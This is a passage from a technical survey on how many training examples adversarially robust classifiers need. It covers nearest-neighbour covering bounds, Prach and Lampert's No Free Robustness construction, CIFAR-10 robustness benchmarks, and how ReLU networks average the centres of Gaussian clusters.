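Most test points must also have a training example that close. Prach and Lampert cut the cube into ⌈1/δ⌉^d boxes with sides of at most δ, so any two points in the same box are within δ of each other. A test point can only fail if it lands in a box with no training example. For a box with probability p, the chance that the test point lands in it and none of the n training examples do is p(1 − p)^n, which is at most pe^(−np) and so at most 1/(en). Adding this over N boxes bounds the chance of failure by N/(en), which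 is 1% when n is about 37N.

With d = 10 and δ = 0.25, there are 4^10 boxes, or about a million. The bound is about 39 million examples, or 37 per box, because it covers the worst possible spread of probability over the boxes. If all boxes are equally likely, the chance of landing in an empty one is about e^(−n/N), and about 4.6 examples per box, or 4.8 million in all, are enough.

By the same argument, the classifier needs a training example within 2(δ − η) of the test point to withstand perturbations of size η, so the requirement grows with η. The table gives the values for d = 10 and δ = 0.25. Only its middle row corresponds to the theorem as Prach and Lampert state it.

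| Perturbation η to withstand | Side of each box | Boxes | Sufficient examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard accuracy) | 0.5 | 1,024 | 38,000 |
| 0.125 | 0.25 | about 1 million | 39 million |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 billion | 370 billion |

Here the bound on the number of examples needed for robust accuracy at radius δ/2 is 2^d times the bound for standard accuracy. Both are upper bounds, so their ratio does not prove a gap, but it suggests why nearest neighbours may be accurate with far fewer examples than they need to be robust. The guarantee is even weaker for Euclidean perturbations, because a box's sides must be shorter by a factor of √d for its corners to lie within δ of each other. The bound then grows like c^d·d^(d/2) for some constant c.

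For images, these bounds require far more examples than any dataset could contain. On CIFAR-10, half the measured separation is 0.106, which gives 10 boxes along each of 3,072 axes and a requirement of 37 followed by 3,072 zeros examples. But boxes that no data can enter do not count in the sum, so N can be the number of boxes the data occupy, called a covering number. This can be far smaller if the data lie near a low-dimensional surface. Prach and Lampert also prove that, without some such restriction, there are separated distributions on which every learner needs a number of examples exponential in d.

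### Sharper rates when the classes touch

The consistency results give no rate at which the robust error falls, as *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (2024) points out. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) give matching upper and lower bounds on the rate for a Euclidean adversary, but for data without a gap between the classes. They assume that the data have positive density everywhere in the cube and that the probability of a positive label, η(x), varies smoothly with x.

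Two numbers describe such a distribution. The smoothness β is 1 if η(x) changes at most in proportion to the distance moved, and larger if it is smoother. The margin exponent α is large if inputs with η(x) close to one half are rare. When η is equally smooth in every direction, the best guarantee that any learner can give on the amount by which its robust error exceeds the lowest possible standard error is of order

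n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + ψ(r),

where ψ depends on the attack radius r but not on n. The first term is the classical rate for learning without an adversary. In this setting, then, the adversary does not slow learning down by more than a constant factor. It adds a fixed cost that no amount of data removes.

The fixed part of the error comes from regions where data are dense and the label probability crosses one half. A classifier that follows the crossing leaves every input within r of its boundary open to attack, while one that gives the whole region a single label makes ordinary errors of order h^(β+1), where h is the region's width. Using a single label gives the smaller robust error in regions narrower than about r^(1/(β+1)), and following the crossing does so in wider ones. For β = 1 and r = 0.01 this width is 0.1, ten times the attack radius, and the learner that achieves the optimal rate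 averages its data over cells at least this wide. A learner that chose its cells for standard accuracy alone might use much smaller ones.

The fixed term is larger when the adversary is stronger. Zhang and colleagues compare their result with a rate that Xing and colleagues proved in 2021 for attacks that do not depend on the trained classifier. With β = 1, α = 0.5 and r = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the fixed term is about 0.001 for those attacks and about 0.03 for an adversary who knows the classifier.

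With α = β = 1, the bound is n^(−2/(2+d)) + r. In ten dimensions, halving the first term takes 64 times as many examples, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about a trillion. The dimension also appears in the exponent here, but it slows standard and robust learning equally. This bound does not apply directly to separated classes, because it assumes positive density everywhere, which rules out a gap between the classes. For separated data, the covering bound remains the available guarantee for nearest neighbours.

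### How close images of the same class lie

Separation helps a nearest-neighbour classifier only if new images lie much closer to training images of their own class than to those of other classes. An image is safe from an adversary who can move it by up to ε if its nearest training image of the same class is more than 2ε closer than any training image of another class.

In their separation study, Yang and colleagues measured the average distance from a test image to the nearest training image with a different label, then repeated the measurement with randomly assigned labels. With about ten random classes, roughly nine in ten training images have a different label from any given test image, so the second average is nearly the distance to the closest training image of any kind. The difference between the two averages is therefore roughly the most by which the nearest same-class image can be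 closer, on average, than the nearest image from another class.

| Dataset | Average distance, real labels | Average distance, random labels | Difference | 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.990 | 0.904 | 0.086 | 0.200 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.479 | 0.475 | 0.004 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.274 | 0.271 | 0.003 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.492 | 0.483 | 0.009 | 0.010 |

On CIFAR-10, the nearest image of the same class is, on average, hardly closer than the nearest image of another class. The average difference is less than 2ε on all four datasets, so the guarantee does not apply to a typical image. This does not prove that an attack would succeed, and some images do have a close neighbour of their own class.

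Yang and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the experiment. They argued that images of the same class lie closer together than images of different classes, because the smallest distance between differently labelled CIFAR-10 images rose from 0.125 with random labels to 0.212 with the real ones. However, the smallest distance depends on a single pair of images, so a few near-duplicates within a class are enough to explain the change. Covering requires every typical test image to have a close neighbour, within about 0.15 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, but the average distance to the nearest image is three times that.

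MNIST is the most favourable of the four, but testing a nearest-neighbour classifier on attacks aimed at another model can overstate its robustness there. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), a nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78% accuracy at ε = 0.5 on perturbations designed to fool an adversarially trained network, whose accuracy fell to 0%. The nearest-neighbour classifier's robust accuracy must be lower than 78%, because at ε = 0.5 an adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Attacks designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier produced images that began to look like digits of the wrong class.

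Collecting more photographs would reduce the distance from an image to its nearest neighbour very slowly. Prach and Lampert model the chance that a random image lies within distance t of a given one as proportional to t^D, where D acts as an intrinsic dimension. The typical distance to the nearest of n images then shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/D). They estimate from subsets of CIFAR-10 that D is about 28, so halving the distance takes 2^28 (about 270 million) times as many images. They calculate that bringing the nearest neighbour to a distance of about 1 would take at least 10^31 images. The perturbations in their experiments have a Euclidean length of only 0.14.

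## A separated binary distribution that needs exponentially many samples

The box-counting guarantee for nearest neighbours grows exponentially with the dimension, even when the classes lie far apart. A better learner might need far fewer examples, but Prach and Lampert prove that on some separated distributions no learner does. They call the result "No Free Robustness", after the no-free-lunch theorem, a classic result that no learner does well on every possible labelling of the inputs. For every sample size n, they construct a family of two-class distributions with three properties:

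1. On every distribution in the family, some classifier has 100% robust accuracy.
2. A single learning algorithm finds a linear classifier with 100% standard accuracy on every distribution in the family.
3. For every learning algorithm, the robust accuracy after n examples, averaged over the family, is below 51%.

### One tiny coordinate that reveals the label

Each input has d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 coordinates. The first d − 1 are independent fair coin flips with values +1 and −1. A rule φ assigns a label, +1 or −1, to each of the 2^(d−1) patterns these flips can form. The last coordinate is δ times the label, where δ is a small number such as 0.01. For example, with three coordinates and δ = 0.01, if φ assigns +1 to the pattern (+1, −1), the input is (+1, −1, 0.01). The family contains one distribution for every possible rule.

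The first two properties are easy to show. A classifier that rounds the first d − 1 coordinates to ±1 and applies φ is always right, even under any perturbation smaller than 1, because rounding restores the pattern. The linear classifier that returns the sign of the last coordinate is also always right on unperturbed inputs. It is the same for every rule, so a learner that always outputs it needs no data.

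That learner knows in advance which coordinate to read, but a learner without this knowledge also needs very few examples. It can look for a coordinate whose sign always matches the label or always opposes it. When d = 23, each of the 22 other coordinates does this on 13 examples with a probability of about 1 in 4,000, so 13 examples identify the right coordinate more than 99% of the time.

### Why every learner fails under attack

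An adversary who can move inputs by δ can set the last coordinate to zero, and the proof needs only this attack. The attacked input is the pattern followed by a zero, so only the pattern carries information about the label.

Prach and Lampert average over all rules by drawing φ at random, which amounts to one fair coin flip per pattern. Since the patterns have the same distribution whatever the rule, the order of the draws can change: first the n training patterns and the test pattern, then the coins. If the test pattern is not among the training patterns, its coin is independent of everything the learner has seen, and the learner's answer is wrong with probability one half. If the test pattern is among them, the proof generously assumes that the learner is right. The training set contains at most n different patterns, so this happens with probability at most n/2^(d−1). The average robust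 error is therefore at least

½(1 − n/2^(d−1)) = ½ − n/2^d.

The choice of d makes 2^d at least 128n, so the error is at least 49.2%.

For n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the construction has d = 23 and 4,194,304 patterns. The learner sees at most 1.2% of them, and its robust error averaged over the rules is at least 49.4%. Few rules are much easier than the average, because for any one learner and training set, the error on the unseen patterns is an average of more than four million coin flips, with a standard deviation of about 0.025 percentage points. A learner can do well on a particular rule only if it is biased towards that rule before training.

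The bound is also nearly tight. A learner that memorizes the label of every pattern it has seen and guesses on the rest has an average robust error of ½(1 − 2^(1−d))^n, the lowest any learner can achieve. The table gives this error for d = 23.

| Training examples | Patterns seen | Lowest average robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.2% | 49.4% |
| 1 million | 21% | 39.4% |
| 4.2 million | 63% | 18.4% |
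| 16.4 million | 98% | 1.0% |

Reaching 1% robust error takes about 16.4 million examples, more than a million times the 13 needed for accurate standard classification. Each additional binary coordinate doubles the number needed for robust learning. In the two-Gaussian model, by comparison, the ratio is of order √d, and √23 is less than 5.

### What separation and rounding leave undone

The classes are as far apart in sup norm as the data allow. Inputs with different labels have different patterns, so they differ by 2 in at least one coordinate, and no two inputs differ by more than 2 in any coordinate. A robust classifier can withstand perturbations up to 1, but an attack of size 0.01 is enough to defeat every learner with too few examples. In the lower bound that Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved for linear classifiers, by contrast, the adversary's radius is close to the largest that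 any linear classifier can withstand.

Rounding turns the robust problem into the ordinary problem of learning φ from clean bits, as it does on binary data. That problem is hard because φ can be any rule. Without the last coordinate, the data would be purely binary and both standard and robust learning would take 16.4 million examples, so the robust sample-complexity gap would be exactly 1. Adding this tiny coordinate makes standard learning easy but leaves robust learning as hard as before.

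Robust learning from few examples therefore needs a third condition, that a few examples are enough to identify the rule on the robust coordinates. The Bernoulli model meets this condition because its rule is a vote of the bits with a fixed sign for each. More complicated rules can meet it too. Suppose the learner knows that φ is a parity, the product of some unknown subset of the 22 bits. Each example then gives one linear equation about which bits belong to the subset, and 29 examples determine the subset with probability above 99%. The learner can then round any attacked input and compute its label, with no robust errors. With the same patterns, separation and attack as before, robust learning now needs 29 examples instead of 16.4 million.

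This is also why the theorem is consistent with Hanneke and Shaeiri's result that robustness does not increase the worst-case number of examples needed to learn a fixed class of classifiers. The class of all rules on 22 bits has VC dimension 2^22, so learning it takes millions of examples in the worst case even without an adversary.

Other researchers had already used a small feature that reveals the label. Prach and Lampert note that several papers use similar distributions to show that robust classification needs larger models or more computation. The label bit in Gourdeau and colleagues' construction plays the same role, but there the obstacle is computing time. In the No Free Robustness theorem, the obstacle is the number of examples, which even a learner with unlimited computing power cannot avoid.

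### Robust accuracy against training-set size

A random rule on bits is a poor model of photographs, because similar photographs usually have the same label. Prach and Lampert therefore looked for milder forms of the same difficulty in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small colour photographs.

They measured certified robust accuracy, a lower bound on robust accuracy that counts a test image only if the network provably labels it correctly under every allowed perturbation. The proof relies on 1-Lipschitz networks, whose class scores, taken as a vector, never move farther in Euclidean distance than the input does. If an adversary moves the input by ε, the difference between two scores can change by at most √2·ε. An image is certified if its true class outscores every other class by more than that. The experiments use a Euclidean radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, so the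 required lead is about 0.2.

Prach and Lampert trained networks on random subsets of each dataset, making proportionally more passes through smaller subsets so that every network had the same amount of training. On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set raised certified robust accuracy by about five percentage points, to about 62% with the full 50,000 images. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was almost flat at the smallest sizes and then rose, while on MNIST it leveled off as it approached 100%. Training longer on a fixed number of images helped much less than adding images.

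The steady rise on CIFAR-10 differs from the theoretical example, where doubling the data from 50,000 to 100,000 examples lowers the best possible robust error by only 0.6 points because nearly all patterns remain unseen. On CIFAR-10, a learner can evidently learn something about other photographs from new ones.

The rise also does not by itself measure a gap between robust and standard learning, since standard accuracy improves with data too. Prach and Lampert suggest a reason for the logarithmic shape that would apply to both kinds of learning. Suppose a classifier's answer on a test image depends on a few relevant training images, such as its nearest neighbours. The nth training image is one of them with probability proportional to 1/n. These probabilities add up to a total proportional to log n, so each doubling of the training set adds roughly the same number of useful images. Prach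 and Lampert offer this as an intuition and do not claim to know the cause.

Other checks suggest that the difficulty is generalisation. A 1-Lipschitz network without convolutions (layers that apply the same small filter everywhere in the image) reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, even at a radius of 1, but did much worse on test images. Another network design reached either 93.2% standard accuracy or 61.7% certified robust accuracy, depending on one setting in the loss function. So these networks can fit the training data robustly, and they can generalise when robustness is not required, but no setting in these experiments achieved both.

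The trend continues beyond 50,000 images, though less steeply. Prach and Lampert added up to a million images from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into images. Their 1-Lipschitz networks gained less and less as the data grew, perhaps because the networks stayed the same size. The best 1-Lipschitz network they cite, from another group, reached 78.1% with a million generated images. That group filtered the generated images with a model trained on 940 million images, so the result draws on far more than the CIFAR-10 data.

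### Directions that carry the label but not robustness

The theorem depends on a feature that predicts the label but is too small for a robust classifier to rely on. To look for such features in CIFAR-10, Prach and Lampert split the images into their 3,072 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered from most to least variation across the dataset. They kept only some of the components and trained a standard network and a 1-Lipschitz network on the result. All figures are percentages, and standard accuracy is the standard network's accuracy on test images.

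| Components kept | Share of variance | Standard accuracy | Certified, training images | Certified, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 64 | 31 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 89 | 61 |
| 513–3,072 | 2 | 85 | 9 | 9 |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74 | 86 | 65 | 35 |
| All | 100 | 94 | 93 | 62 |

Components 513 to 3,072 contain only 2% of the variance, yet a standard network classifies 85% of test images correctly from them, while the 1-Lipschitz network does no better than chance. The first 16 components contain most of the variance, and without data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images) a 1-Lipschitz network gets certified accuracy of 97% on the training images. But on test images even the standard network reaches only 43%. Combining the two groups gives a dataset that resembles the theoretical one, with large features that are easy to fit but generalise poorly and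 small features that generalise but do not support robustness. On this dataset, standard accuracy is 86% and certified robust accuracy is 35%.

The resemblance is partial. Prach and Lampert built the combined dataset by removing components 17 to 512, the components that make robust classification of real CIFAR-10 images possible. Components 1 to 512 alone give 61% certified accuracy, almost the same as all 3,072. Even on the combined dataset, accuracy is well above the 10% expected from random guessing.

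It is also unclear whether the first 16 components determine the label. In the theorem, the large coordinates always determine it, and the learner only needs enough examples to learn how. Sixteen components describe little more than the broad arrangement of light and colour in a picture, so a cat and a dog may well have nearly the same values. If so, no number of examples would bring robust accuracy near 100%. Training on many more images with the same components removed would help show whether robust accuracy is limited by too few examples or by too little information in the images, but the experiments do not include this.

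A group of components with small variance can still be useful for robustness. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how large the discarded parts are. The pixels of CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about a quarter of their range, so the total variance of an image is about 190. Components 513 to 3,072 contain 2% of that, which corresponds to a Euclidean length of about 2, or 14 times the attack radius. An adversary cannot erase these components completely, and two images of different classes usually remain far enough apart in them for some robust classifier to exist. The more likely problem is that the useful signal is spread thinly over 2,560 directions, where a small coordinated change can cancel it, as in the two-Gaussian model. The last 1,024 components fit the theorem better. They contain 0.02% of the variance, a length of about 0.2, so an attack of 0.14 can remove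 most of what is there. A standard network still reached 39% test accuracy on them, but the 1-Lipschitz network could not robustly classify even its training images.

### Sup-norm robustness on CIFAR-10 in 2026

Most work on CIFAR-10 uses a much stronger adversary than Prach and Lampert do. The usual sup-norm limit of 8/255 allows changes of Euclidean length up to 1.74, about 12 times the radius they use. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences at this limit by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. This accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

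In April 2026, the top entry had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% standard accuracy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained this network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* on 300 million generated images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set. A modified version scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%. The best entries that list no extra or generated images had about 58% robust accuracy. The 300 million images and larger networks together therefore raised robust accuracy by less than 16 points over more than 12 doublings of the data.

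Wu, Song and colleagues report a slightly higher result outside the leaderboard in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, with 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% standard accuracy. They used 50 million generated images and a transformer, a type of network that represents an image as a sequence of patches. They also varied the share of generated images while keeping a smaller network's design and training schedule fixed. Under a 40-step gradient attack, the smaller network's robust accuracy was 56.9% with only original images, 73.8% with 90% generated images, and 73.6% with only generated images.

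These gains need not come from new data in the theorems' sense. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) explain in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that the standard recipe needs no additional real images to train the diffusion model, so every generated image derives from the same 50,000 photographs. Sample complexity counts independent draws from the true distribution, and a generator adds none. The 17-point improvement in Wu and colleagues' comparison therefore suggests that adversarial training on the original images had left much of their information unused. This does not contradict the lower bounds, which assume that the learner has no prior knowledge of the distribution. A diffusion model has some built in, because its design favours certain kinds of images.

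More generated data will probably not close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted a formula that predicts the loss from network size, number of images and image quality. Extrapolated to unlimited images of perfect quality, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

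In a small study, people looked at attacked images that had fooled the best network, and some no longer fitted their original labels. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this happens to about 10% of attacked test images, which puts human accuracy at only about 90%. Prach and Lampert take human vision as evidence that an accurate and robust classifier exists for images, which is the first property in their theorem. This is plausible at their small Euclidean radius. But at a sup-norm limit of 8/255, a classifier that keeps the original label on every attacked image would have to disagree with people on about one image in ten.

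## Clustered data: few samples suffice, but ordinary training misses the robust classifier

The random rule on bits takes many samples to learn because it has a separate label for every pattern. When data fall into a few clusters, each with a single label, there are far fewer labels to learn, so little more than one example per cluster is enough to learn a robust classifier. But a neural network trained in the ordinary way on the same examples may not be robust.

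### The cluster model

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) studied a mixture of k Gaussian clusters. Each cluster has a fixed label and a centre vector of length √d. To generate an example, we pick a cluster at random and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ ≤ 1 to every coordinate of its centre. The centres are nearly orthogonal, so any two lie about √(2d) apart.

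The clusters must also be few. If p is the largest inner product between two different centres (in absolute value) and Δ = 4σ√d·ln d, the condition is

k(p + Δ + 1) ≤ (d − Δ + 1)/10.

This requirement is stricter than it looks. By a calculation not in the paper, 10,000 dimensions allow at most 26 clusters with exactly orthogonal centres if σ = 0.01. If σ = 1, even two clusters need about 1.4 million dimensions.

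### Why a robust classifier exists

If two clusters have different labels, an adversary who can move inputs by half the distance between their centres, about √(d/2), can make the clusters overlap. A rule that assigns each input to the nearest centre withstands perturbations of nearly that size, even when σ = 1 and the noise vector is about as long as the centre itself. This is because only the noise along the line between two centres can bring an input closer to the boundary, and it has a standard deviation of just σ. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved both claims for exactly orthogonal centres. At radius √(d/2), every classifier has a robust error at least as large as the smaller class's share of the clusters. The classifier with the lowest standard error is nearly a nearest-centre rule, and it withstands almost that radius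 when the noise is small or the dimension large.

A small neural network can do nearly as well. In a two-layer ReLU network, each neuron computes max(0, ⟨w, x⟩ + b) with weights w and bias b, and the network's score is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. Frei and colleagues use one neuron per cluster, with w equal to 4/d times the centre, b = −2, and the cluster's label as the output weight. At a cluster's centre, its own neuron outputs 4 − 2 = 2, while ⟨w, x⟩ + b is about −2 for the others, so they output zero. Without noise, an adversary must move the input a Euclidean distance of about √d/2 to change the label. With noise, Frei and colleagues guarantee robustness up to √d/8. This covers every sup-norm attack of size up to 1/8, where the centres' coordinates are typically of size 1.

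### Why few examples are enough

Two examples from the same cluster have an inner product of about d, while two from different clusters have an inner product much closer to zero. A learner can therefore group examples by cluster without cluster labels, and can use even a single example as a rough estimate of its cluster's centre.

Noise in that single example reduces robustness only moderately. Suppose σ = 1, the centres are orthogonal, and a nearest-neighbour rule uses one training example per cluster. The squared distance from a fresh input to its own cluster's example is about 2d, and to any other example about 4d. The two examples are about 2√d apart, so the input is about (4d − 2d)/(2 × 2√d) = √d/2 from the boundary between them. This is about 71% of the largest perturbation radius any classifier can withstand.

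The learner needs at least one example from each cluster, and k ln²d random examples make this very likely. Far fewer are enough when k is small. For example, 150 examples include all of 16 clusters with a probability of 99.9%. Standard learning also needs not many fewer than k examples, because a learner has to guess the label of any cluster it has not seen. Robust learning therefore needs more examples than standard learning by at most a logarithmic factor.

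### What ordinary training finds

Frei and colleagues then asked which classifier a two-layer ReLU network learns from such a sample. They analysed gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the logistic or exponential loss. These losses keep falling as scores grow, so the weights grow without bound and only their direction settles. Earlier work had shown that once the training loss drops below 1/n, this direction converges to a stationary point of a margin problem, which is to find the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its label.

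With high probability over the sample, every such stationary point has low standard error but is easy to attack. Let z be a suitable multiple of the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative ones. Subtracting z from positive inputs and adding it to negative ones changes nearly all the network's predictions. When both classes have a constant share of the clusters, z has length at most of order √(d/k). Some classifiers withstand perturbations of order √d, which is larger by a factor of order √k.

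More data, wider networks and different starting weights do not help ordinary training find the robust classifier, as long as the training loss falls below 1/n. For d = 10,000, 16 clusters and a 1% chance of failure, the theorem's conditions allow any sample size from about 1,400 to about 50 million. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* had proved a similar result in 2022 for attacks on the training points themselves. It assumed that these points are nearly orthogonal, which requires fewer points than dimensions.

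### A worked example with 16 clusters

The figures in this example are calculated from the definitions, not taken from any of the papers. Let d = 10,000 and σ = 0.01, with 16 orthogonal centres of length 100, eight for each label. The network has two neurons and no biases. The positive neuron's weights are the sum of the positive centres divided by d, and the negative neuron's weights are the sum of the negative centres divided by d. The score is the positive neuron's output minus the negative neuron's. An input at a positive centre scores 1 − 0 = 1, so the network labels it correctly.

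The adversary moves this input by 6.25 against the direction of each positive centre and by 6.25 along that of each negative one. The 16 moves are perpendicular, so the combined perturbation has length 6.25 × √16 = 25. The input now has a component of 93.75 along its own centre, −6.25 along each of the seven other positive centres, and 6.25 along each negative centre. The positive neuron's sum is 93.75 − 43.75 = 50, and the negative neuron's is 8 × 6.25 = 50. The score is therefore zero, and a slightly longer perturbation flips the label.

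The same perturbation barely affects the network with one neuron per cluster. The active neuron's output falls from 2 to 1.75, and no other neuron switches on. That network fails only when the perturbation reaches length 50, and the nearest-centre rule fails at about 71, regardless of the number of clusters. With k clusters, the averaging network fails at 100/√k, which is 12.5 for 64 clusters and 6.25 for 256. This is also the largest margin any hyperplane can have on these data, so the averaging network is no more robust than the best linear classifier.

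A network with one neuron per cluster also needs the bias to be robust. If all 16 neurons have b = 0, a perturbation of length 33 can change the label, because its small components along the eight negative centres add up. The bias of −2 keeps a neuron at zero until the input has a large component in its direction.

### Why neurons learn averages

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, traced the averaging to the start of training. If the initial weights are very small, the neurons change direction long before they grow. A positive neuron turns towards a sum of the training points that activate it, with negative examples subtracted. In a ReLU network, every active point has the same weight in this sum, whatever its angle to the neuron. This pulls the neuron towards the average of the positive centres, and Min and Vidal conjectured that it stays there.

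Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved a version of the conjecture for ordinary gradient descent with finitely many steps. The weights of every positive neuron end up close to the same multiple of the sum of the positive centres, and the negative neurons behave likewise. Standard accuracy is then nearly 100%, and robust accuracy at a radius of order √(d/k) is nearly zero. The proof assumes fixed output weights, exactly orthogonal centres and, up to constants, at least k⁷ examples and k¹⁰ dimensions. Ignoring the constants, that is ten million examples in ten billion dimensions for ten clusters. But Li and colleagues saw the same averaging in a simulation with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples, so the proof's requirements are probably much stricter than necessary.

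### Finer labels

Li and colleagues found that gradient descent learns the robust classifier if each training example is labelled with its cluster instead of its class. They train a network with k outputs, convert these to probabilities with softmax, and subtract the total probability of the negative clusters from that of the positive ones. Each neuron then aligns with a single centre, and robust accuracy is nearly 100% at a radius of order √d. The network needs no bias because the largest output dominates the softmax.

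A network can fit the finer labels without being robust. Li and colleagues construct one in which the weights for each cluster are the sum of all the centres in its class, with the cluster's own centre counted twice. It fits the cluster labels almost perfectly but is not robust to perturbations with a radius of order √(d/k). Robustness therefore depends on which of the well-fitting networks gradient descent finds.

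In this model, cluster labels add no information to a large enough sample, since a learner could recover the clusters from the inner products. In experiments on real images, Li and colleagues merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups of five, and MNIST's digits into odd and even. On both two-way tasks, networks trained with the ten original labels had higher accuracy under attack than networks trained with the two merged labels. But unlike the model's cluster labels, the ten original labels add information about the pictures, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of averaging.

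### A different activation function

Min and Vidal keep the two original labels and change the activation function instead. Their polynomial ReLU raises a neuron's ordinary output to a power p and divides it by the length of the weight vector to the power p − 1. For an input of length 1, this multiplies the ordinary output by cos^(p−1) of the angle between the input and the neuron. (Their centres have length 1, and the radii here are rescaled to centres of length √d.)

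The change alters the pull on each neuron early in training, because each active point now has a weight proportional to cos^(p−1). Suppose a neuron has cosines of 0.6 and 0.3 with two positive centres. With p = 1, both centres pull equally, and the neuron turns towards their average. With p = 2, the pulls are in the ratio 2 to 1, the same as the cosines, so neither centre gains on the other. With p = 3, the ratio of the pulls rises to 4 to 1, so the neuron turns towards the nearer centre.

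Min and Vidal proved only parts of this in 2024. Their 2025 paper proves that for p above 2, gradient flow reaches a classifier that withstands perturbations of size nearly √(d/2), without training on adversarial examples. The theorem assumes squared loss, equal numbers of examples from each cluster, small noise and small initial weights. In a simulation with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a two-layer network with p = 3 came close to this robustness. A two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer network, a tanh network and logistic regression all fell well short of it.

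The new activation also helped on real images, but perhaps not for the reason in the theory. In classifying MNIST digits as odd or even, accuracy under sup-norm attack rose with p, and standard accuracy was slightly higher than with ReLU. However, the neurons did not learn individual digits, and robustness also improved on the ordinary ten-digit task, which lacks the hidden clusters the theorem requires.

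### Adversarial training

Adversarial training penalises averaging. In the worked example, an adversary with radius 30 can make the averaging network misclassify every training example, while the network with one neuron per cluster still classifies them all correctly. The averaging network therefore can't minimise the adversarial loss at that radius, but this doesn't show that gradient descent will find the better network.

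*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives a partial answer for a simpler model. It proves that, under certain conditions, a form of gradient flow on the adversarial loss approaches the best robust classifier. However, the trained classifier is linear in the input it labels, and no linear classifier can withstand perturbations larger than about √(d/k) on balanced clusters.

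Training can also be slow to reach a robust limit. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) trained two ReLU neurons on the points −1 and 1 on a line, without an adversary. Gradient descent moves the decision threshold towards 0, the most robust position, but for almost every initialisation the remaining distance shrinks only like 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) gives an example in which adversarial training of a linear classifier converges slightly more slowly, at a rate of ln ln t/ln t.

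### What a sample allows and what training extracts

In the worked example, a nearest-neighbour rule with 1,400 training examples withstands perturbations of length about 70. A ReLU network that averages the centres fails at length 25, whether it is trained on 1,400 examples or 50 million. An experimenter who trained only such networks and attacked them at a radius of 30 would see robust accuracy near zero at every sample size, and might wrongly conclude that robustness needs an enormous amount of data unless they also tried a different learner.

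On CIFAR-10, the curve of robust accuracy against training-set size likewise depends on the training method as well as the data. But the cluster model alone can't explain those curves, because CIFAR-10 images show little clustering by class in pixel space. Clusters are easier to find in the features of pretrained networks, and Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) look for robustness guarantees there in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*. Such guarantees carry over to the images only if the features are stable under small pixel changes, and the image tokenizers' features were not stable before retraining.

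## Sparse signals and sparse weights

Like the network that averaged the cluster centres, a linear classifier that spreads its weights over many pixels is fragile because an adversary can make many small changes that together greatly lower its score. A sup-norm attack of size ε can lower the score by up to ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, the adversary can lower the score of a linear classifier with unit-length weights by 1.74 if the classifier weights all pixels equally. If it puts equal weights on only 50 pixels, the adversary can lower the score by 0.22. Independent noise with the same variance in every pixel disturbs both scores equally, because its effect depends only on the Euclidean length of the weights.

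Sparse weights help only if a few coordinates are enough to predict the label. Let aᵢ be the average of yxᵢ, which measures how strongly coordinate i agrees with the label. A weight wᵢ adds at most |aᵢwᵢ| to the average score, and the adversary removes ε|wᵢ|. If |aᵢ| is below ε, any nonzero weight on coordinate i lowers the average robust score. This is why adversarial training on the Bernoulli model discarded coordinates that agreed only weakly with the label.

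### The extra term for linear classifiers

Rademacher complexity measures how easily a class of classifiers can fit random noise in the sample. Each of the n training examples gets a random sign ξᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability. The complexity is the expected value of the highest correlation that any classifier in the class achieves between its scores and these signs. With high probability, the test error is at most the share of training examples that score below a chosen margin γ, plus twice the complexity divided by γ, plus a small term that accounts for chance in drawing the sample. The same bound holds for robust error, with robust scores in place of ordinary ones.

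Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, compared the two complexities for linear classifiers whose weights have an ℓp norm of at most W. The ℓp norm is the sum of absolute weights for p = 1 and the Euclidean length for p = 2. Let q be the number with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Under a sup-norm attack, the complexity exceeds its ordinary value by at most

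ε·W·d^(1/q)/√n.

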